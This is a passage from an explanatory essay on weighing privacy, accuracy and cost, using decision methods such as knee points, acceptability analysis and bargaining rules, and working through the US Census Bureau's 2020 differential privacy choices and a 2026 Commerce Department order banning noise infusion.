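For C in the first column, the best trade is a move to D, which gains 4 points for 6 units of ε. If the city writes 86% as 0.86, the knee moves from C to A, though nothing else has changed. The choice of units therefore has the same influence as a parameter, although Giovannelli and colleagues list the lack of user-set parameters as an advantage of their method.

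Judging a bend by eye has the same difficulty. Analysts often choose how many groups to sort data into by looking for an "elbow" in a chart. According to *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (2022), the chart looks much the same even for data with no groups in it, and rescaling the axes can change where people see the elbow. Robert Thorndike, whom the paper credits with the method, already imagined readers asking about the units.

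A knee is still useful if the same option is the knee on several reasonable scales. C is the knee whether the city measures privacy by ε or by its logarithm, and the two results together are better evidence for C than either alone.

### Adding only what shares a unit

Councillors who refuse to put a price on privacy may still be willing to add up costs in dollars. *Differentially Private Multi-Objective Selection* (Farias, Brito and colleagues, 2024) suggests this kind of partial aggregation. An analyst adds up the objectives that belong together, such as costs in the same currency, then applies the Pareto test to the total and the remaining objectives.

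The city's table has a single cost column, with C's building cost spread over five years, and in that table C dominates E. If the city kept building and running costs in separate columns, E would be Pareto-optimal, because C has an upfront cost and E does not. Combining the two costs requires only a judgement about the number of years.

The city can go further if the council accepts the earlier rate of $2,000 a year for a point of accuracy. Subtracting the value of the accuracy above 70% from each option's cost leaves two columns:

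| Option | ε | Net yearly cost (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 80 |
| B | 1 | 82 |
| C | 4 | 28 |
| D | 10 | 10 |

A now dominates B, so B drops out however much privacy is worth. The same is true at any price below $2,500 a point. Partial aggregation shortens the list to A, C and D but does not choose among them. The value judgement is in deciding what to combine in one column, since a tenant's extra week of waiting, unlike a clerk's wages, is not already in dollars.

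Choosing an option can itself reveal something about the data, a problem that the city's search for a front left open and that Farias and colleagues also address. Their method adds randomness to the choice and favours options that few others beat on every objective. In the city's case, A, B, C and D would tie for the top score, so the method would pick one of them at random with equal probability. If the city wants to distinguish between them, it has to supply weights, which their second method accepts.

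### Counting the weights under which each option wins

Instead of agreeing on one set of weights, the council can try all of them and count how often each option wins. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, describe the usual method. A computer draws many sets of weights at random and works out the weighted sums for each. If p(w) is the probability of a set of weights w, the share for option x is

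share(x) = Σ p(w), added over every w that ranks x first.

When the decision maker has expressed no preferences, analysts usually treat all weights as equally likely. With only three objectives, the shares can be calculated exactly as areas of a triangle. For the city they are:

| Option | Share of wins, privacy scored on ε (%) | Average winning weights (privacy, accuracy, cost) | Share of wins, privacy scored on log ε (%) |
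|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.6 | 0.76, 0.10, 0.15 | 26.9 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.70, 0.27, 0.02 | 0 |
| C | 40.8 | 0.43, 0.30, 0.27 | 6.5 |
| D | 45.6 | 0.12, 0.43, 0.45 | 66.5 |

The third column uses the ε scale and shows the weights a typical supporter of each option would have to hold. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which applies the method to rankings of countries, presents this as a way to learn about weights without fixing them first. A councillor who backs D can see that its typical supporter gives privacy a weight of only 0.12.

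The option that wins most often is not always the best compromise. On the ε scale, D wins most often, but C beats D under 54% of the weights, and it beats A under 87% and B under 90%. D still has the most wins in the table because A or B ranks first under some of the weights where C beats D. Arcidiacono and colleagues report both the share of weights that gives each option each rank and the share under which each option beats each of the others. A council that asked for only one of these could be misled.

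Treating all weights as equally likely is also a judgement. The case for equal weights rests on the same assumption, and both depend on how many columns the table has. The scale matters even more here than it did for the knee, since C's share falls from 41% to under 7% when the city scores privacy on the logarithm of ε.

One firm preference can narrow the weights considerably. Suppose the council agrees only that A is better than D. The analyst then discards every set of weights under which D scores higher than A. On the ε scale, C wins for 52% of the remaining weights, A for 44% and B for 3%. On the logarithmic scale, A wins for 94%. Arcidiacono and colleagues also use such comparisons to make some of the remaining weights more likely than others. For the official who allowed privacy weights from 0.5 to 0.7 and fixed the cost weight at 0.2, C wins in two-thirds of the range and A in one-third,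 but she still has to decide whether two-thirds is enough to choose C.

### Bargaining between objectives

Economists have long studied how people who want different things might agree on a deal, and some researchers apply the same rules to objectives. They treat privacy, accuracy and cost as three parties to a negotiation. For each party, they compare an option with the outcome if the talks fail, which is called the disagreement point.

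John Nash's rule multiplies the parties' gains over the fallback. If uᵢ(x) is the value of option x to party i and dᵢ is the value of the fallback, the rule picks the option with the largest

(u₁(x) − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^w₂ × (u₃(x) − d₃)^w₃,

among the options that leave no party worse off than the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use this version for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories are the parties, and the exponents are the person's confidence in each. In Nash's original rule all the exponents are equal. For a city, unequal exponents would be weights again, and equal ones would be a decision to count the objectives equally.

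The rule that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 looks at shares of the possible gain. Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, write the share for party i as

rᵢ = (dᵢ − sᵢ)/(dᵢ − bᵢ),

where sᵢ is the option's value, bᵢ is the best value available and smaller values are better. The rule picks the Pareto-optimal option that gives every party the same share. A short list rarely contains such an option, so the city would take the one whose smallest share is largest. If the fallback is the worst value in each column, this is the worst-shortfall rule with equal weights.

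The units don't affect either rule's choice. Switching from dollars to euros multiplies every saving by the same number, which leaves the order of the products unchanged and cancels out of the shares. Moving the zero of a scale also makes no difference, because both rules use only differences from the fallback. The weighted product gave different answers for accuracy and error, but these rules don't, because a rise from 60% to 86% accuracy is the same gain as a fall from 40% to 14% error. The theorems about scales don't apply to bargaining because its comparison of two options also depends on the fallback's figures.

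So the fallback has to carry the judgement. Suppose the city already uses an old program that is 60% accurate and costs $100,000 a year. These are the Nash products with equal exponents, for three possible values of the old program's ε:

| Old program's ε | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 800 | 490 | 520 | ruled out | A |
| 20 | 3,900 | 2,660 | 16,640 | 15,000 | C |
| 50 | 9,900 | 6,860 | 47,840 | 60,000 | D |

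For C in the second row, the gains are 16 units of ε, 26 points and $40,000, and 16 × 26 × 40 = 16,640. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks the same winners, though the last row is close, with a smallest share of 0.81 for D and 0.80 for C. Under both rules, the worse the city has protected privacy in the past, the less private its new software will be. As in a negotiation, a bad fallback puts a party in a weak position, but the people whose letters are in the archive did nothing to deserve that position.

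It is also unclear what the fallback should be when the parties are not people. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that talk of theories bargaining is only metaphorical, and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement. The fallbacks they consider are the worst value for each party, the average result when a randomly picked party decides, and doing nothing. If the city uses the worst values in the table, it chooses C, because A, B and D each have the worst figure in some column and get a product of zero. If the fallback is doing nothing, and clerks go on sorting letters by hand, ε is 0 and every option makes privacy worse, so the city would never buy any software. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes a related weakness of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, under which everybody has to settle for the fallback if one party can gain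 only when the others gain nothing.

Binois and colleagues suggest that the parties could state the worst values they would accept and use those limits as the fallback. A limit of 4.5 on ε would give C under the threshold method but A when used as the fallback, because C is only just inside the limit and so improves privacy very little over the fallback.

Taking a logarithm can also change the result of bargaining. With the old program's ε at 50, scoring privacy by the logarithm of ε changes the winner from D to C under both rules. Binois and colleagues warn that a party could rescale its objective to influence the result, and propose using ranks instead. For each objective, an option's score is the share of the tested options that are no better. With these scores, C wins on any scale. But the scores depend on which options the engineers tested. If they tested four more versions, all with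 an ε of 12, an accuracy of 88% and a cost of $55,000, D would win, although D dominates all four.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that, for moral theories, bargaining is worse than at least one version of a method that works much like a weighted sum. A city may find bargaining most useful as a check on a decision, provided that the city tries more than one fallback.

### Regulators and builders

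Sometimes the parties are real. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, model a company that builds software and cares only about accuracy, a privacy regulator and a fairness regulator. Each regulator sets a limit and fines the builder in proportion to any excess. The builder chooses the model that minimises

error + p × max(0, ε − privacy limit) + f × max(0, gap − fairness limit).

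The gap measures unequal treatment between groups, and p and f are the fines converted into lost accuracy. The regulators set the limits and fines, and the outcome is the model that the builder releases.

A fine enforces a privacy limit only if it is large enough. In the city's example, suppose the limit is ε = 1 and the supplier, who ignores cost, would rather sell the most accurate program. With no fine, it delivers D. If the fine for each excess unit of ε is equivalent to losing one point of accuracy, D is worth 90 − 9 = 81 to the supplier, C is worth 86 − 3 = 83 and B is worth 74, so it delivers C and still breaks the limit. It delivers B only if the fine is more than 4 points per unit. The fine is therefore also a trade-off rate, and the regulator has to know the front to set it.

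Yaghini and colleagues simulated the game with programs that classify photographs of faces or handwritten digits. The players started from a shared estimate of the front and took turns adjusting the limits, fines or model. After each round, the simulation trained a new model and updated the front. Without fines, every game ended with the builder breaking the privacy or fairness limit. For one set of face photographs, the researchers chose a privacy fine at the knee of a chart of violations. This fine and a suitable fairness fine together brought violations close to zero without reducing accuracy. But the software then left more photographs unclassified, and a smaller fairness fine would have let it classify up to 8% more.

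The regulators don't know how much a fine matters to the builder, so in one simulation they had to raise the fines twice before the builder met all the limits. But they don't need the builder's data. When the two sides used different collections of face photographs, the game still settled in much the same way.

When the builder moved first, its models were on average 5 points more accurate and answered 5 points more of the queries than when the regulators moved first. The gap between groups grew by only 0.02, but ε was 4 higher. Yaghini and colleagues therefore advise regulators to announce their limits first. They also warn that the front differs between tasks, so limits that work for one may be too strict or too loose for another.

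This advice assumes that the regulators' limits are right. Letting the builder go first gained 1.25 points of accuracy for each extra unit of ε. Leaving aside fairness and unanswered queries, an official who would give up less than 1.25 points of accuracy to lower ε by one unit would prefer to let the builder go first.

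## The United States census as a worked decision

The US Census Bureau has faced the same problem as the letter-sorting city, but on a national scale and with one law protecting privacy and another calling for accurate counts. In 2021 its officials decided how much privacy to give up for accuracy. In 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the bureau, banned the method they had used.

### Two legal duties

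The Constitution requires a population count every ten years to determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. The Census Bureau must also send the states detailed counts for redrawing their voting districts. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) explains that these counts must cover very small areas so that mapmakers can build districts of equal population. They must also include voting age, race and ethnicity, because the Voting Rights Act forbids discriminatory maps. The smallest area is the census block, which averaged 29 residents in 2010.

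Title 13 of the US Code forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that would let a reader identify a particular person's answers. Employees who disclose answers unlawfully can go to prison.

In the 1970 census the Bureau left out tables that covered fewer than five households. Users disliked the gaps, and the Bureau came to think that suppression on this scale did not protect people well enough. From 1990 to 2010 it relied on swapping, exchanging the records of similar households in nearby areas before compiling the tables. In 2000 and 2010 it swapped only households with the same number of adults and the same number of children, so swapping did not change any block's total population or number of adults. The Bureau keeps the swapping rate secret because publishing it would weaken the protection.

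### Rebuilding the records

Suppose a block has three residents. One published table shows a man aged 40 to 44, a woman aged 25 to 29 and a woman aged 70 to 74. The same table for White residents shows only the man and the older woman, and a table of residents by race shows one Asian resident. The younger woman must be Asian, so a landlord who knows that a woman in her late twenties lives on the block can learn her race from the census.

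In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Bureau researchers Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables from 2010 to rebuild records for the whole country, showing each resident's block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker can confirm from the published tables alone that the rebuilt records match the records the Bureau used, after swapping, to make the tables.

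A rebuilt record has no name, so the researchers matched the records to lists of names with blocks, sexes and ages. A match counted as correct if it led to the right person with the right race and ethnicity. Abowd and Hawes give the results for 276 million people:

| List of names | People matched (%) | People matched correctly (%) | Share of matches that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial databases | 60.2 | 24.8 | 41.2 |
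| The Bureau's own confidential file | 97.0 | 75.5 | 77.8 |

The second row stands for an attacker who knows exactly where everybody lives.

Several researchers disputed these claims. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each one attaches different identities to the records. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) criticised randomness in the matching and a logical fallacy in how the Bureau confirmed its matches. Others objected that the attack was no better than guessing. For example, anyone can guess a resident's race in a block where everyone is White.

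The 2023 experiment answers both objections for part of the population. In the blocks where the attacker can confirm the records, only one reconstruction is possible. These blocks have 3.4 million residents who are the only person of their sex and age band in their block and don't belong to its most common racial or ethnic group. Guessing the most common group is always wrong for these people, whom swapping was supposed to protect most, but the attack was right for 95% of them.

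They make up about 1% of the population, and the attacker must already know their block, sex and age. A critic can reasonably consider the harm small, since the attacker learns only race and ethnicity. But Title 13 makes no exception for small harms. The experiment also left out 2010 tables that describe households and family relationships.

### Adding noise from the top down

For 2020 the Bureau considered heavier suppression, heavier swapping and differential privacy. It chose differential privacy, in a system called the TopDown Algorithm. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, describe how it works for the redistricting tables:

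1. Count the people in each of 2,016 categories, which combine voting age, ethnicity, race and type of residence. Do this for the nation and for every state, county, tract, block group and block.
2. Add random noise from a bell curve to these counts and to various subtotals.
3. Starting with the nation and working down, adjust the noisy counts until they are whole numbers, none is negative and the parts add up.
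4. Write an artificial record for each person counted, and make the published tables from these records.

Adding noise only to the blocks would be simpler, but the errors would add up in the totals for larger areas. If the noise in each of the 5.9 million blocks that could have residents had a standard deviation of 1 person, the national total would have a standard deviation of about 2,400. Splitting the same privacy budget equally among the six levels would give a standard deviation of about 2.4 at every level, including the nation.

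The Bureau published a few counts without adding noise. These were each state's total population, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied shared residences, such as prisons and dormitories.

### How the committee set ε

The Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee was responsible for the decision. According to a Census Bureau memorandum (2019), a 2018 rehearsal used an ε of 0.25 and came with a warning that the data might be too inaccurate for any real use. Between October 2019 and November 2020, the Bureau released trial data produced by applying the new system to the 2010 census, with an ε of 4 for the tables about people. Users complained about the errors.

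The committee then used a form of the threshold method. It set a minimum accuracy and asked its staff to find the smallest privacy loss that would achieve it. In at least 95% of areas, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to stay within 5 percentage points of its original value. The staff ran over 600 trials to find settings that met this target, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). The resulting settings had an ε of 10.3 for people and 1.9 for housing, or 12.2 in total, and the Bureau released trial data using them in April 2021.

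In the following month the bureau received 48 detailed comments and recommendations from two advisory committees. Users wanted better figures for tribal areas, small towns, racial and ethnic groups, and occupied homes. The policy committee met for four and a half hours in total between June 3 and June 8. On June 9 the Census Bureau (2021) announced an ε of 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing, for a total of 19.61. It rejected a request for nearly perfect block counts, saying they would leave no effective privacy protection.

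The April settings already met the redistricting target, so raising the privacy-loss budget from 12.2 to 19.61 added accuracy beyond the required minimum. The committee was now weighing accuracy against privacy rather than just meeting a limit. Ron Jarmin, the acting director, said that the decisions "strike the best balance" between usable statistics and privacy, but the announcement does not give the rate at which the committee traded one for the other.

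The committee also had to divide the budget between areas and tables, which amounts to setting weights within the accuracy objective. The Bureau kept its accounts in ρ (rho), a measure of privacy loss that suits bell-curve noise because it adds up exactly across tables. Like ε, it is larger when protection is weaker. These are the budgets for the tables about people:

| Level | April trial ρ | Share (%) | Final ρ | Share (%) |
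|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 0.05 | 5 | 0.06 | 3 |
| States | 0.16 | 15 | 0.90 | 35 |
| Counties | 0.08 | 8 | 0.28 | 11 |
| Tracts | 0.05 | 5 | 0.43 | 17 |
| Block groups | 0.18 | 17 | 0.78 | 31 |
| Blocks | 0.53 | 51 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Total | 1.05 | 100 | 2.56 | 100 |

Because state totals were already exact, 92% of the state-level budget went to counting the people in tribal areas separately from everyone else in the state. At the tract level, 47% went to the table of race by ethnicity and 38% to total population. Other users would have divided the budget differently. People who draw districts need detail on race in the smallest areas, while those who estimate population between censuses care more about age and larger areas.

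Between April and June the total budget more than doubled, but the blocks' budget fell to a fifth of its April level. An attacker who knows somebody's block group and wants to find out which block they live in can learn only from the block-level counts. Leaving aside the exact counts, the guarantee against this attack corresponds to an ε of about 3 in the final settings, compared with about 7 in the April trial. The committee's changes made the data more accurate overall and more private against this attack.

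### Checking the figure of 19.61

The parts do add up to 19.61, but adding them overstates the privacy loss. Abowd and colleagues explain in a footnote to the 2022 paper that the Bureau did this to make the total comparable with earlier releases, and that adding the ρ values before converting to ε is more accurate. With a total ρ of 2.63 and a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, their formula for the conversion gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)) = 2.63 + 2√(2.63 × 23.03) = 18.2.

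A tighter formula, which roughly reproduces the announced 17.14 for people, gives about 17.4 for the total.

The Bureau's definition also compares a database with one in which a single person's record has been replaced, while the city's ε concerned adding or removing a record. Under the city's definition, the same census noise would have about half the ρ and an ε of about 12. Comparing the census figure directly with the ε of 10 for the city's option D therefore overstates the difference in privacy loss.

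The total privacy loss is higher than this figure for two other reasons. The figure leaves out the counts that the Bureau published exactly, and it covers only the redistricting tables. *Census TopDown* (2022), an outside study of the effects on redistricting, describes the system's overall privacy guarantees as poorly understood. In October 2022, after more trial data and 11 comments, the committee approved additional privacy loss for the next and much larger release, the Census Bureau announced.

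An ε of 19.61 would let an attacker's odds grow by a factor of over 300 million, so the worst-case guarantee provides almost no assurance for all the tables combined. This ε is also many times higher than the 2.52 in Abowd and Schmutte's school-funding example. The case for the system therefore depends on how the privacy budget is divided among the tables and on attack tests, as Cyffers and the panel of privacy specialists would both expect at such a value.

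### Measured errors

Abowd and colleagues ran the final settings on the 2010 census and compared the results with the original records. They also give two simulations of the errors that any census makes by missing people or counting them twice. The table shows average errors in total population, in people:

| Area | Error from noise | Ordinary census error, first simulation | Ordinary census error, second simulation |
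|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 4.8 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| County | 1.75 | 117 | 964 |

The noise is negligible for counties. Even in the 35 counties with at most 1,000 residents, the average error was 1.3 people. For blocks, the noise is about as large as the ordinary errors, and for the smallest blocks it is large compared with the population. Blocks with one to nine residents were off by 3.3 people on average.

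The errors are also biased, because published counts can't be negative. Noise can only raise the count of an empty block, and such blocks gained 2.7 people on average. Since the totals for larger areas are nearly fixed, other blocks must lose people to offset these gains. Half of the blocks with 1,000 or more residents lost at least 26. Block groups with the least racial and ethnic diversity gained 1.7 people on average, and the most diverse lost 2.9. These errors are small, but they don't cancel out as purely random errors would.

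The data met the redistricting target for towns and other places with as few as 200 residents, better than the original goal of 500. The Bureau also tested 73 sets of districts supplied by the Justice Department, and the data were reliable for all of them. A larger privacy-loss budget would have improved accuracy only slightly at that point, since raising ρ by 10% reduced typical errors by only about 3%.

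Even if census figures are accurate on average, a reader may be unable to judge the figures for a single town. Simon Kissane, commenting on a blog post about the census, points to Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish town in New York State. The 2020 results show 17 Native American and 12 Pacific Islander residents there. Kissane doubts that these residents exist, but cannot tell whether the figures come from noise, mistakes on forms or real people.

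Abowd and Hawes compare the new system with a heavier version of swapping, using the 2010 records and the attacker with the Bureau's own file:

| | 2010 swapping | Heavier swapping | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, county residents under 18 | 0 | 256 | 10 |
| Average error, county residents 65 and over | secret | 431 | 13 |
| People matched correctly (%) | 75.5 | 46.6 | 27.4 |
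| Correct matches for unusual residents (%) | 81.4 | 33.4 | 24.0 |

"Unusual residents" are the only people of their sex and age band in their block and don't belong to its most common racial or ethnic group. On these measures, differential privacy dominates heavier swapping. It does not dominate the 2010 method, which counted children exactly but protected people much less. The Bureau ran this comparison itself and tested one setting of each method, so the results show only that this version of swapping was a bad option.

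### The order of June 4, 2026

The new system had political opponents from the start. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public, notes that Republican officials in Alabama sued to block it. The case ended without stopping the release, and states drew their voting maps with the noisy data.

Five years later, the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees the Bureau, signed Department Administrative Order 216-26. The text, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), applies to all statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the national accounts. It ranks three methods:

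- Coarsening, which means rounding, grouping or giving ranges, is the preferred method for every product.
- Suppression is a last resort, for cases where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would largely defeat the purpose of a product.
- Noise infusion "shall not be used for any statistical product."

The order does not override any law, so Title 13 still applies. The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to a dataset. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, published in August, interprets this to include swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method either. The Bureau says existing publications will stay as they are, and outside researchers and its own staff may still use other methods in papers that carry a disclaimer.

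The Department says it aims to give the public "accurate and objective information". Its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise, even where no law required it, had undermined confidence in the Department's products. Eichamer did not respond when NPR asked for examples.

In Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and six co-signers predict less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. The co-signers include John Abowd, who led the adoption of the 2020 system as the Bureau's chief scientist, so both have a stake in it. Their main example is a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The government publishes only combined totals, none of which covers a single firm. With invented staff numbers, the totals are:

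| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both North Bend firms | 17 |
| Both South Bend firms | 38 |
| Both breweries | 42 |
| Both bottling companies | 13 |
| The two publicly owned firms (North Bend brewery, South Bend bottler) | 20 |

Adding the totals for the breweries and the publicly owned firms counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting the South Bend total and halving the result gives (42 + 20 − 38)/2 = 12 employees at the North Bend brewery. Subtraction then gives the numbers for the other three firms.

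The example shows that grouping alone can fail, the flaw that the reconstruction experiments exposed. It is a weaker argument against rounding, which the order also allows. If the government rounded the five totals to the nearest ten, the brewery could have anywhere from 8 to 16 employees. A competitor could not work out the exact number but would still learn a good deal, and more overlapping tables would narrow the range.

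Data users worry most about small places. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents, and that some may be hard to report on at all. It adds that even critics of the 2020 system worry about the order. Abowd told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable.

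### Effects on data releases

The most prominent early disruption was to the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey that is the only source on poverty and health insurance for smaller areas. In August the Census Bureau (2026) said that, because of the order, it was still working out a release date for the 2025 one-year results. On September 4 over 100 businesses, nonprofits and academic organisations asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to postpone the order, according to The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick* (2026). The Coalition on Human Needs' *Heads Up* (2026) reported that the Bureau apparently hoped to publish the survey later in the year.

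| Product | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| American Community Survey | One-year results delayed; gradual change of method, complete by 2029 |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| County Business Patterns | Search for a replacement for noise |
| Most economic indicators | None, because they already rely on suppression |
| 2030 census | New research plan; trial data for public comment in mid-2027 |

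At a statistics conference in August, Bureau leaders said that they were not discontinuing any data products, according to the Data Foundation's *Understanding the Department of Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance Order 216-26*. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that officials also conceded that the rule would make some data impossible to publish. Both statements can be true, because the Bureau can keep a product but publish fewer or broader tables in it.

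The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) is more positive. It was about to adopt noise for its company surveys but switched to grouping and rounding, which it says lets it publish more data. Since it had not yet introduced noise, it appears to be comparing grouping and rounding with its older method, so its statement does not show that they allow it to publish more than noise would have.

### A ban is not a weight

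The order rules out methods because of how they work, regardless of their privacy and accuracy. It forbids noise at any ε, even one so high that nearly every count would be exact. Its preference for coarsening over suppression also ranks methods rather than objectives. The order describes accuracy as a primary objective, which sounds like giving it a larger weight, but the Department could have done that by telling the Bureau to raise ε, as the committee did in 2021.

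Removing options cannot improve the Pareto front, for the same reason that adding one cannot worsen it. If a banned option was Pareto-optimal, the front gets worse at that point. Desfontaines makes the same point about the order in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, arguing that taking tools away does not remove the trade-offs.

A small example shows the harm the ban can do. In the city's example, a journalist knows of 412 letters about rent and wants to find out whether a councillor wrote another. Rounded to the nearest ten, 412 and 413 both become 410, so the journalist learns nothing. But if the journalist knows of 414 letters, the published figure is 410 without the councillor's letter and 420 with it, which reveals whether the councillor wrote. No finite ε therefore describes the protection that rounding gives. Rounding also has an average error of 2.5,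 compared with 2 for noise at ε = 0.5, so the noise dominates rounding on worst-case privacy and average error.

Rounding does better on other measures. Its error never exceeds 5, while the noise would be off by more than that about 8% of the time. A reader can also be sure that a figure rounded to 410 stands for something between 405 and 414. If accuracy means that no published statement is false, coarsening is perfectly accurate but loses detail. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, treat availability, accuracy and confidentiality as three objectives in a "triple tradeoff". A ban on noise can look like a gain in accuracy to someone who leaves out availability, even if a mapmaker who needs block counts gets only county counts.

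A ban cannot improve the list of options, but it could improve the option officials choose. A council that expected its purchasing office to keep picking D might do well to remove D from the table. Someone who thought the 2021 committee had accepted too much error in small towns could make this argument for the order. But a stricter accuracy floor would have dealt with that complaint and left the Bureau free to find the best way to meet the floor.

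The best argument for the order adds simplicity or public trust as an objective, in which case coarsening may be Pareto-optimal even where noise gives better privacy and smaller errors. Brookings' *What's the noise* reports that supporters consider the traditional methods more transparent and easier to understand. Residents of Kiryas Joel can see what "fewer than 20" means, but few could explain what the TopDown Algorithm did to a count. Transparency in the stricter sense of disclosing the method favours differential privacy, because the Bureau could publish the code and settings for the 2020 system but had to keep those for swapping secret.

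Trust is also harder to score than the Department's statement suggests, because people can lose it in two ways. They may stop believing the figures if they know the government has altered them, or stop answering the census if they think others can work out their answers. Abowd and Hawes note that the Bureau has long studied how beliefs about confidentiality affect response rates, so it could estimate the second effect. Neither the order nor the Department's comments to NPR include figures for the first. Without such figures, banning noise in every product acts like giving strict priority to avoiding it, since no gain in detail or privacy can outweigh the ban. A separate rule for each product would have allowed for the fact that coarsening barely affects a national indicator but could make a table of block populations useless.

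The Pareto test also assumes that everyone wants each objective to move in the same direction. Dwork and the co-signers doubt that this holds here. They say that politics drives the order, and quote the Center for Renewing America, founded by White House budget director Russell Vought. The Center had complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to establish individuals' status even if the census asked about citizenship. A high ε would be an advantage to anyone who wanted to establish that status. The Department does not give this as a reason, and Title 13 would forbid publishing such information.

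The two decisions also differed in when the public could see the options. In 2021 users had five sets of trial data and could point to a tribal area or a small town where the errors were too large. The 2026 order came without any trial data. Elected politicians and their appointees can fairly claim the policy choice of how much accuracy is worth. But trial data can show whether one method dominates another, and the order settled that question about a year before the first trial data for the 2030 census should appear.
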